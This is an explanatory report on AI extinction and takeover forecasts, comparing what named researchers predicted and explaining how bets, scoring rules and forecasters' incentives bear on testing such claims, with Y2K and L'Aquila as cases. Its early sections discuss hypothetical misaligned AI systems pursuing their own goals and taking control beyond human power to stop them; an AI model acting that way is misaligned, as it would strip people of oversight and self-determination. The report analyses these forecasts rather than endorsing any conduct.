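# Doubt about AI extinction risk: what forecasters gain or lose, and how to test their disagreement

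## What the two sides forecast, and how forecasts are normally checked

Some researchers and company leaders think that artificial intelligence could kill every human being, perhaps within a few years. Others think the chance is so small that money and attention should go elsewhere. People on both sides publish probabilities, which are very far apart. In this report, a *doubter* is someone who publicly gives AI-caused extinction a very low probability, and a *concerned forecaster* is someone who publicly gives it a substantial one. Opponents and newspapers use other words, such as "skeptic" and "doomer", which tend to imply a judgment. Before anyone can test who is right, they have to find out what each person has forecast, which quite often is something other than extinction.

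### Three events under one word

*Extinction* means the death of all humans. *Takeover* means that AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot stop them, whether or not humans survive. A *survivable catastrophe* is a disaster that kills many people but leaves others alive to judge who foresaw it. A takeover might kill everyone, kill many people but not all, or in principle kill nobody. People could also use AI to build a weapon that caused a catastrophe without an AI takeover.

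The usual shorthand, "p(doom)", covers several outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It quotes several forecasts, none with a deadline. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, though Hinton added that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25%, but for "a catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun, a doubter, gave no number and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

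The same article includes a chart from a survey of experts, who put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. The 21.5% doesn't show that the experts agree with Musk's 20%, because the chart doesn't limit catastrophic harm to extinction. Catastrophic harm from false information, for example, would presumably leave survivors.

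Individual speakers also combine extinction with other outcomes. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a much broader claim than extinction alone. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports this remark and several like it. In November Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, included even more outcomes. He gave "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) stops you from living normally, because you are dead, enslaved, or caught up in the damage from something like a war or a released bioweapon. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him in full. A probability for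 several outcomes joined by "or" is at least as high as the probability of any one of them, so Shlegeris's estimate implies a maximum of 20% for extinction within the year but no minimum.

### What Christiano said

The most quoted forecasts of late 2026 come from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. The short version in circulation, from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), gives a 10% chance of takeover within one year, and close to 50% within three if AI labs fail to take proactive steps. Both parts of this summary need some correction.

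Takeover is the right word for the event. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, Christiano described AI systems that pursue their own goals and "call the shots". He said an ordinary person, or Donald Trump, would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon after. But he did not include deaths in the definition, and said that a takeover in which everyone lived would still end human self-determination.

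The one-year figure comes from Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview of 16 November in which Christiano described "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He was giving a rough size, not a precise 10%. He said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third on the current trajectory, again if nobody slows down, and thought it quite likely that people would lose control along the way. If "quite likely" means better than even, multiplying the two gives a risk above 16%, which is consistent with his estimate of significantly more than 10%.

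The phrase "proactive steps", attached to the three-year figure, is EconoTimes's wording, and the condition Christiano stated was stricter. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the fullest quotation, in which he calls the risk "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". A lab that took a few modest safety measures would not meet that condition, and Dellinger reports that Christiano told the same audience that companies like OpenAI are not going to build as fast as they can. The coin flip is therefore his forecast for a scenario he does not quite expect. For the scenario he does expect, he said that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, but gave no number.

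Two months earlier, in a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he had estimated the all-things-considered risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He added that the figures express subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates. His tone grew more urgent between September and November, and his one-year estimate may have more than doubled, from 4% to 10%. But his November wording, that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, is also consistent with an unchanged estimate of 4%, because the halfway point between 1% and 10% on a ratio scale is about 3.2%.

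Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, leads with another of Christiano's claims from the lecture, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This forecast differs from the earlier ones. It has no date and does not require extinction or even takeover. It also does not imply a probability above one half, since the most likely of many causes of death can have a much lower probability than that.

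### The gap on extinction itself

Two public forecasts concern extinction in the strict sense. VandeHei and Allen report that on 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had grown sceptical of spending on existential risk, guessed in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million (10⁻⁷) in each of the following ten years. He had bet money on his view against Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who put the chance of doom at about 90% if artificial general intelligence arrives, which he expected within five years.

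Hubinger's and Grilo's forecasts are nearly comparable once they cover the same length of time. Grilo's one in ten million a year comes to 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰ over ten years, which is almost exactly one in a million. Hubinger's figure is more than one in ten. The forecasts differ by a factor of at least 100,000, over decades that mostly overlap. The gap on AI extinction may be even larger, because Grilo's figure covers extinction from any cause and the part due to AI can only be smaller.

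Setting Grilo beside Christiano is less fair, though people do it. One in ten against one in ten million is a factor of a million, but the first number is for takeover and the second for extinction. What connects them is the chance that a takeover kills everyone:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover)

If the chance of takeover this year is 10%, and half of all takeovers would kill everybody within the year, the risk of extinction by this route is 5%. If only one in a hundred would, the risk is 0.1%, still ten thousand times Grilo's figure. The risk would fall to his one in ten million only if all but one in a million takeovers left some humans alive at the end of the year. The difference in wording therefore accounts for part of the gap, maybe a large part, but a real disagreement remains. Doubt about extinction also doesn't imply doubt about takeover.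 Someone could consistently accept Christiano's 10% chance of takeover and think extinction a hundred times less likely.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo (Grilo) | 2024 | Extinction | Each year for ten years | None | 0.00001% |
| Colbourn (Grilo) | 2024 | "Doom" | Not stated | General AI arrives | About 90% |
| Hubinger (VandeHei and Allen) | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | More than 10% |
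| Christiano (Christiano) | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano (Wells) | November 2026 | Takeover | Three years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
| Christiano (Patel) | November 2026 | Takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Shlegeris (Dellinger) | November 2026 | Death, enslavement or serious disruption | One year | None | About 20% |

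### How an ordinary forecast is checked

To be checkable, a forecast needs a probability, a date and *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. "It will probably rain soon" has none of these. "There is a 70% chance of rain in the city tomorrow" has the first two but still lacks resolution criteria. These could be that the gauge at the airport collects at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight, according to the weather service's published record. With such criteria, even opponents can agree on who was right.

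The AI forecasts above show how easily reports can get the parts of a forecast wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". (The post Hubinger was answering did mention the end of the decade, which may be the source of the date.) Hubinger's own period runs to September 2036, so a scorer who trusted the restatement would close the question more than five years early. Wilkins makes a worse mistake by attributing Shlegeris's 20% to Christiano, which gets both the forecaster and the event wrong. Even the date a forecast was made can need checking. EconoTimes has the Toronto lectures running to 13 November, but the organiser's page, the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, gives 9 to 11 November. Christiano made his three-year forecast on the first night, so it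 falls due on 9 November 2029.

There are two common ways to hold a forecaster to account once the date has passed. The first is a bet. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and Ben thinks it is 40%. A ticket that pays €10 if it rains is worth €7 to Ann and €4 to Ben. If Ben sells her one for €5.50, each of them expects to gain €1.50. By tomorrow night one of them will have lost money, either because their forecast was wrong or because they were unlucky.

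The second is a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known and needs no opponent. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Ann's 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is again better, Ann gets −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

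For middling probabilities, the two scores mostly rank forecasters the same way. They differ more over events that a forecaster considered nearly impossible. Suppose one person gives rain in the desert a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it rains. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large. A forecast of 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

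Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that only the honest probability gives the best expected score. If Ann believes 70% and reports some other number r, her expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

and this is lowest when r is 0.7. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and so does retreating to 50% to look modest. Under the logarithmic score the honest report costs her 0.61 on average, against 0.76 for 90% and 0.69 for 50%. Not every plausible formula has this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. Ann would then expect 0.42 if she reported her honest 70%, and only 0.30 if she claimed to be certain of rain. A rule like that teaches people to exaggerate.

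A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If Ann is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, and even in a hundred such days, there could easily be 65 or 75 wet ones by chance. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a man who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. His average Brier score is 0.21. If a woman says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated, her average score is 0.09.

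Checking forecasts this way requires people to be around afterwards. Whether or not it rains tomorrow, someone will be there to read the gauge, the loser will be able to pay, and the winner will be able to spend the money. This would still be true, though barely, after a catastrophe that humanity survived. It may not be true after an AI takeover, because people could be alive but not free to use a court or a bank. After extinction, nobody could score the forecasts, pay or be paid, so the person who said 90% and the person who said one in ten million would both receive nothing.

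## Working out who gains and who loses in each outcome

One might say that doubters lose little if they are right and gain nothing if the alarmists are right. Testing that claim requires considering outcomes other than extinction. AI might cause a survivable catastrophe, people might avert a real danger by taking precautions, or there might never have been any danger.

### The payoff table

Suppose Dora, a doubter, and Carl, a concerned forecaster, each stake $100 on whether AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2035. In an ordinary bet, the loser pays the winner $100 after that date. A *prepaid bet* has the same stakes but pays Carl first. Dora gives him $100 today, and he gives her $200 at the end of 2035 if humanity still exists.

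| | Extinction | Survivable catastrophe | Danger averted by precautions | No danger at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: ordinary bet | Owes $100, never pays | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Dora: prepaid bet | −$100 | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Dora: reputation | Nobody left to blame her | Blame | Looks right, but was wrong | Right, perhaps with little credit |
| Carl: ordinary bet | Wins $100, never collects | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
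| Carl: prepaid bet | +$100, to spend before the end | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Carl: reputation | Nobody left to praise him | Credit for the warning | Looks wrong, but was right | Wrong, but can say the warning helped |

The terms of the bet determine who gains or loses money. The effects on reputation are guesses about how people would react, and some of the evidence below goes against them. The extinction column also assumes that extinction would be fairly sudden. If AI killed people over several months, people might believe Carl before the end, though it would be a miserable time for him.

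Dora wins her $100 even if AI kills a billion people, because the bet was about extinction. If they had bet on whether an AI disaster would kill at least a million people, she would lose in that column. The payoffs in the last two columns are the same because the bet depends on whether people survived, not why.

### Testing the slogan

The slogan roughly fits the prepaid bet. If Dora is right, she goes nine years without her $100, then gets it back plus another $100. If she is wrong, she gets nothing back, and Carl has had what Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls "extra spending money during the Last Days". Bryan Caplan, an economist and a doubter, first made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 for the promise of $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. He was concerned with what else he could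 have done with the money, and thought of the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years (Caplan, 2017).

The slogan describes an ordinary bet poorly. If Dora is right, she wins $100 rather than "losing little." If she is wrong, she gains nothing, but that is true of anyone who loses a bet. The unusual part is that she never pays Carl, even though he was right.

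This makes the ordinary bet useless as a test of what either of them believes. Suppose Carl is 90% sure of his forecast. If the bet were about rain, he would expect to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80. Since it is about extinction, winning is worth nothing to him, and he expects to lose 0.1 × $100 = $10. He should refuse, however sure he is. Dora should accept even if she secretly agrees with Carl's 90%, because she would still expect to gain $10.

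Reputation and ordinary scoring rules work the same way. If extinction and no danger were the only two possibilities, people who cared only about looking right afterwards would side with the doubters whatever they believed. Most people care about other things too. Yudkowsky had Caplan announce that he "strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed". Yudkowsky proposed the bet, half in jest, to exploit Caplan's record of winning every bet he made.

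### When survivors can assign blame

A doubter loses this protection if a disaster leaves survivors. In 2009 an official commission met in the Italian city of L'Aquila after a series of small tremors. Days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people there. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, with assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the population. Eos reports that a court found all seven guilty in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists but left De Bernardinis with a two-year sentence, which he might not have to serve. According to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes after some five years of investigations, trials and appeals.

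The case shows that people who reassure others about a risk can suffer for it, even if the courts eventually clear them. It doesn't prove that anyone's forecast was bad, since an unlikely earthquake can still happen.

How far this restrains doubters about AI depends on how many of the possible disasters would leave survivors. A doubter who dismissed AI danger altogether would have to answer for the mistake in nine cases out of ten if nine in ten disasters left survivors, but in only one case out of ten if one in ten did. A doubter who had dismissed extinction but warned of smaller disasters would have a good defence. Dora would also be $100 richer under the terms of her bet, though the money probably wouldn't improve her reputation.

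### When a warning works

Carl has the opposite problem. If people listen to him, take precautions and avoid the disaster, his warning looks like a false alarm. The best-known dispute of this kind is over the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The US spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), which also cites an estimate of $500 billion for the world. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Scientific American described disillusioned people asking how they had been "taken in", and officials replying that they had averted the problem, not exaggerated it. Twenty years later, Newsday found that people remembered Y2K, if at all, largely as a joke.

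Some of the Y2K danger was real. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes tests in which engineers turned the clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler did the same at a car plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. That is a low rate, but Kraft regarded every controller as critical to safety or quality. Engineers also missed some faults. A laboratory system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

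The case that Y2K was a false alarm comes from places that prepared much less. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that repairs there covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, but neither country had serious trouble, nor did the many small businesses that had done nothing. Quiggin had also made a forecast that people could check in advance. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing during 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

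Thomas replies that countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. Suppliers had already corrected much of their software, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin answers that Australia should then have waited too. Waiting would have made sense for any one country, but not for all of them, because somebody had to pay for the tools. Italy is also a weaker comparison than it seems. Figures that Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center put its spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, about half the US figure of $195. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country relies on computers, and the center existed to promote preparation, but the figures still suggest that Italy spent a substantial amount.

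The precautions probably averted some real failures, and much of the money probably went on dangers that never existed. Each side concedes part of this. Quiggin accepts that critical systems deserved a vigorous repair effort. Thomas, who had led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting business, admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services. The Senate committee defended the spending as necessary, but reported that late-1999 analysis put the failure rate of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines) at 0.001%. Earlier projections of 2–3% were too high by a factor of at least 2,000.

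People can therefore mistake a correct warning for a wrong one, and Y2K shows that they can also make the opposite mistake, at least inside organisations. Quiggin argues that managers who proposed repairing minor systems only if they failed risked blame and lawsuits, while those who wanted to check everything ran little risk, because they could credit any quiet outcome to the checking. Writing in *Y2K* 25 years after the event, he recalled that "everyone claimed victory", and that doubters like himself got "vindication, but no credit". The public mocked the warnings while the institutions congratulated themselves, so Carl's reputation after an uneventful 2035 may depend on whom he works for.

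Evidence from elections suggests that voters give little credit for successful prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparation was worth about $15 in avoided damage. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes newer research that partly contradicts this, finding that Americans favour prevention and vote for candidates who put it first. It also criticises the earlier approach for inferring opinions from votes without asking people. Both findings could be true, since voters may well support prevention when a candidate promises it and still fail to notice, years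 later, that it worked.

Before Y2K, anyone could change the date on a machine and see what would happen without repairs. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this among the possible reasons why the repairs succeeded. Researchers can test an AI model in a laboratory, but they can't run the next ten years without precautions to see whether AI causes extinction. If Dora and Carl are both alive in 2036, they may disagree about why they survived for as long as Y2K veterans have disagreed about why so little went wrong.

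### Private stakes and social stakes

Dora and Carl's personal gains and losses are tiny compared with the harm their advice could do to everyone else. Suppose an essay by Dora persuades governments to drop a precaution, and this raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, while Dora's own chance of dying rises by only one in a million. Now suppose an essay by Carl leads to restrictions on AI that turn out to be needless and cost the world $8 billion. If everyone bears an equal part, Carl's share is $1, a hundredth of what he would lose to Dora in their bet.

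These numbers are invented, and the two harms differ in kind, though a doubter would add that restrictions can also cause deaths if they delay a useful medicine. Y2K provides a real figure for the cost of precautions. Official estimates put Australia's spending at A$12 billion, or about A$630 for each of its roughly 19 million people, though Quiggin suspects the total is too high. A consultant who pressed for needless repairs would have borne the same A$630 as everyone else and could have earned it back quickly in fees.

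The benefits of being right are just as widely spread. Quiggin argues that society would have gained if more people had been willing to doubt the Y2K programme, but that a doubter who turned out to be wrong would have taken much of the blame. He concludes that there was too little doubt. His argument doesn't transfer directly to doubt about AI extinction, because a doubter who is wrong about that escapes blame. But the same reasoning applies to warnings. If Carl's warning prevented extinction, he would have saved eight billion lives, including his own, but he would owe Dora $100 and probably be mocked.

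### What a motive can change

What forecasters gain or lose is not evidence of whether AI will kill everyone. A doubter who risks nothing by being wrong may still be right, and so may a concerned forecaster who can explain away the absence of a catastrophe. Thomas admits that people who complained of greedy Y2K consultants were partly right, but the Swedish reactor would have shut down no matter who had changed the date.

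A speaker's motive can change how much weight a claim made without evidence deserves. Suppose a factory owner thinks there is a 10% chance that her computers have a serious date fault, and a consultant who sells repairs tells her that they do. He would say this in 90% of cases with a fault and 80% of cases without one. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of his statement if there is a fault divided by its probability if there isn't, which is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. This multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by 1.125, so her 10% rises to about 11%. An engineer with nothing to sell might say the same in 90% of cases with a fault but only 10% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio would then be 9, and her 10% would rise to 50%.

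If the consultant says instead that there is no fault, the owner learns more from him. He would say so in 10% of the cases with a fault and 20% of those without, which gives a ratio of one half and lowers her estimate to about 5%. For the same reason, Thomas's admission that consultants exaggerated is stronger evidence than his defence of their work. If the consultant turns the clock forward in front of her and the production line stops, she can ignore his motives, provided he hasn't rigged the test.

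The same discount applies to Dora when she merely asserts that the risk is negligible and to Carl when he merely asserts that it is high. She will never be held to account if everyone dies, and he can credit his own warnings if everyone survives. At most, the discount reduces an assertion to no evidence, so the listener should keep their earlier estimate rather than believe the opposite.

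## Checking what a forecaster's income and reputation reward

The factory owner could discount the consultant's warning because she knew how he earned his living. A reader can do the same with someone who makes forecasts about AI, by asking four questions:

1. Who pays this person, and which forecast would suit the payer?
2. Who is the audience, and what does it already believe?
3. What will happen to the person if they wrongly reassure people, and what if they wrongly alarm them?
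4. What has the person given up for the view?

The answers help to estimate the likelihood ratio of the person's forecast, and so how much weight it deserves without further evidence.

### Five kinds of forecaster

| | Who pays | Audience | Cost of false reassurance | Cost of false alarm | A real sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Employer, often partly in shares | Colleagues, investors, officials | Blame, shared with the company | Small if colleagues have the same fear | Leaving before the shares are theirs |
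| Safety campaigners | Donors who fear AI | Donors, volunteers, politicians | Failure at their main task | Small if they can credit the campaign | Telling donors that the risk has fallen |
| Academic critics | University, sometimes readers | Other academics, the press | Embarrassment, rarely a lost job | Accusations of hype from colleagues | Conceding a point to the other side |
| Investors | Returns on what they own | Clients, founders, officials | Losses if a disaster sinks their shares | Missed profits | Backing rules that cut the value of their shares |
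| Professional forecasters | Clients, prizes | Clients, rivals | A bad score | A bad score | Publishing every forecast, including the bad ones |

These answers are guesses based on the jobs, and individuals differ. The costs of false reassurance also assume that there are survivors.

The payer's interests sometimes conflict. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors think its models are very powerful, but loses if frightened voters demand that it stop building them. Investors have a reason to play down the danger if they own AI shares, and to play it up if they have bet on those shares falling. A campaigner funded by donors who fear AI would probably lose their support if she stopped fearing it. A critic who made her name by exposing hype would find it awkward to admit that some of the hype was true.

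Some evidence suggests that employers affect forecasts. The economists Mitchell and Pearce examined interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists. Their results suggest that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. This may be because self-employed forecasters need attention, while bank economists risk embarrassing their employers. Bolder people may also prefer to work for themselves.

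### What audiences and contests reward

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out mathematically what forecasters do when they want to look well informed. Suppose an economist's audience expects growth of 2% next year. Her own research points to 6%, and she considers it exactly as reliable as the common expectation. Her honest forecast is then 4%. In general,

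honest forecast = (τ × s + ν × m) / (τ + ν)

where s is the figure her research points to, m is the common expectation, and τ and ν are their precisions (one divided by the variance).

If the audience assumes that she is honest, it can infer from a forecast of 4% that her research pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of 4%, so she would look best informed if the audience thought her research had pointed to 4%. She can create this impression by forecasting 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%. Her wish to look clever has pulled her forecast towards the 2% that everyone already expected.

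An audience that understood the shading would correct for it, so it would no longer benefit the forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become imprecise instead of shaded. The economist might say only that growth will be "above average", which matches her beliefs but leaves out much of what she knows.

A contest with a single prize has the opposite effect. If growth turns out to be 2%, she will share the credit with many rivals, but if it is 6%, hardly anyone else will be close. She therefore forecasts more than 4%, giving her own research more weight than it deserves.

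*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, where the one with the better score wins. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80%. The same is true of small risks. Against a rival who says 5%, someone who believes 10% would expect a 10% chance of winning if she reported honestly, and a 90% chance if she said 1%.

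People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as their contest theory predicts. A laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, partly supports the reputation theory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also behaved in two ways it does not predict.

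Neither theory fits AI extinction exactly. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the audience later sees what happened, and that forecasters don't care what anyone does with their forecasts. But nobody would be left to see an extinction, and until then people can only compare a forecast with what they already believe, which probably pulls forecasts more strongly towards those beliefs. Forecasters on both sides also care how their forecasts are used, because they want to influence laws and donations. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes bias from this kind of motive in a broader model, along with reputation and competition.

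### How betting against disasters can look like skill

A forecaster can easily build a long, reassuring record of being right by betting only against rare events. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows this for people who manage other people's money. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), explains the method step by step.

Suppose a manager with no skill has $100 of his clients' money and wants to beat the market by 10% this year. He sells 110 promises, each paying the buyer $1 if some unlikely event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices. Buyers pay about 9 cents for each promise, or $10 in total, so he holds $110. If the event doesn't happen, he reports a gain of 10% and collects a bonus. If it does, he owes all $110 and his clients lose everything.

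At a fair price, the chance that he gets through the year is at least 1 / 1.1, or 91%. The chance that he gets through T years in a row is at least

1 / 1.1ᵀ

which is 62% for five years and 39% for ten. Out of a hundred managers who did this, about 39 would have a flawless ten-year record, and clients looking only at the returns could not tell them from brilliant investors. Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to the clients whether such a manager is a con artist or has fooled himself.

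A commentator who announces every January that AI will cause no disaster that year is in a similar position. If the true risk were 5% a year, he would still have a 60% chance of a perfect record after ten years, and he could have earned speaking fees throughout. A doubter with real insight into AI would have the same record. The comparison is imperfect because commentators don't collect a premium for every year without a disaster, though investors in AI companies come close.

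Foster and Young found that postponing bonuses, or taking them back after a loss, doesn't solve the problem unless clients can also see what the manager is holding and why. Forecasters can do the equivalent by showing their reasoning. A doubter who explains which abilities AI systems lack, and why those abilities matter, gives other people something to check before any disaster.

### What happens to people who predict disasters

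Warnings can also earn an undeserved reputation. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told the International Monetary Fund that a housing crash and a severe recession were coming, and by the end of 2008 he was famous. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane 2011) lists some of Roubini's later forecasts that were wrong. He said that oil would stay below $40 through 2009, but it ended the year at nearly $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, but it closed above 1,115. He remained a sought-after television guest despite these errors.

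In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied whether this pattern is common. They took forecasts that roughly 50 economists had made for the Wall Street Journal between July 2002 and July 2005, and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey after correctly forecasting high inflation. He had based that forecast partly on a jeans maker telling him it couldn't keep up with demand for a $250 pair. In the two previous rounds he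 had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

For example, suppose ten out of a hundred economists predict a crash every year, and each of the other ninety has a one in ten chance of predicting a real one. When a crash comes, about nineteen economists will have predicted it, and more than half of them will be those who predict one every year.

Denrell concludes that the bold forecasters had poor judgment, but some of them may have been exaggerating on purpose. He says he chose the Wall Street Journal survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. However, Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the same survey as an example of a contest, in which an economist can gain by standing out. Either explanation is a reason to look at a forecaster's whole record. Both can apply to optimists as well as pessimists, since Denrell and Fang counted extreme forecasts in both directions. For example, a doubter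 makes the bold prediction at a conference where everyone expects doom.

The press usually looks for someone to praise or blame only after a disaster, and this alone can make bad forecasters look good. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and gave one imaginary forecaster all the information available beforehand. A second, the "extremist", had the same information but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. People who had predicted calamity every year would benefit in the same way after a survivable AI catastrophe, but not after extinction.

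### L'Aquila and the famine that did not come

In the L'Aquila trial, the judge sentenced each of the seven defendants to two years more than the prosecutor had requested for falsely reassuring the public, according to Physics World. In his written explanation, he said they had taken part, consciously and uncritically, in a "media operation" to calm people. Only De Bernardinis's conviction survived the appeals, and Physics Today notes that the allegation against him concerned his own comments. He had said that the tremors posed "no danger". An expert who wanted to stay out of court would learn from this to avoid speaking to the press, which does not require making better forecasts.

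Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, describes how Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, made headlines before the L'Aquila earthquake by predicting a big one. He based his prediction on radon gas levels, a method most seismologists reject. Officials reported him to the police for spreading alarm, and he had to take his findings off the internet. After the earthquake, prosecutors also prosecuted the people who had reassured the town.

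The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the usual example of a false alarm that did the forecaster little harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million. Ehrlich kept his chair at Stanford University. In 1990 he lost a well-known bet about the price of metals, but he also won a MacArthur fellowship and a share of the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. His critics have mocked him ever since, but in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's most serious flaw was perhaps that it had been too optimistic.

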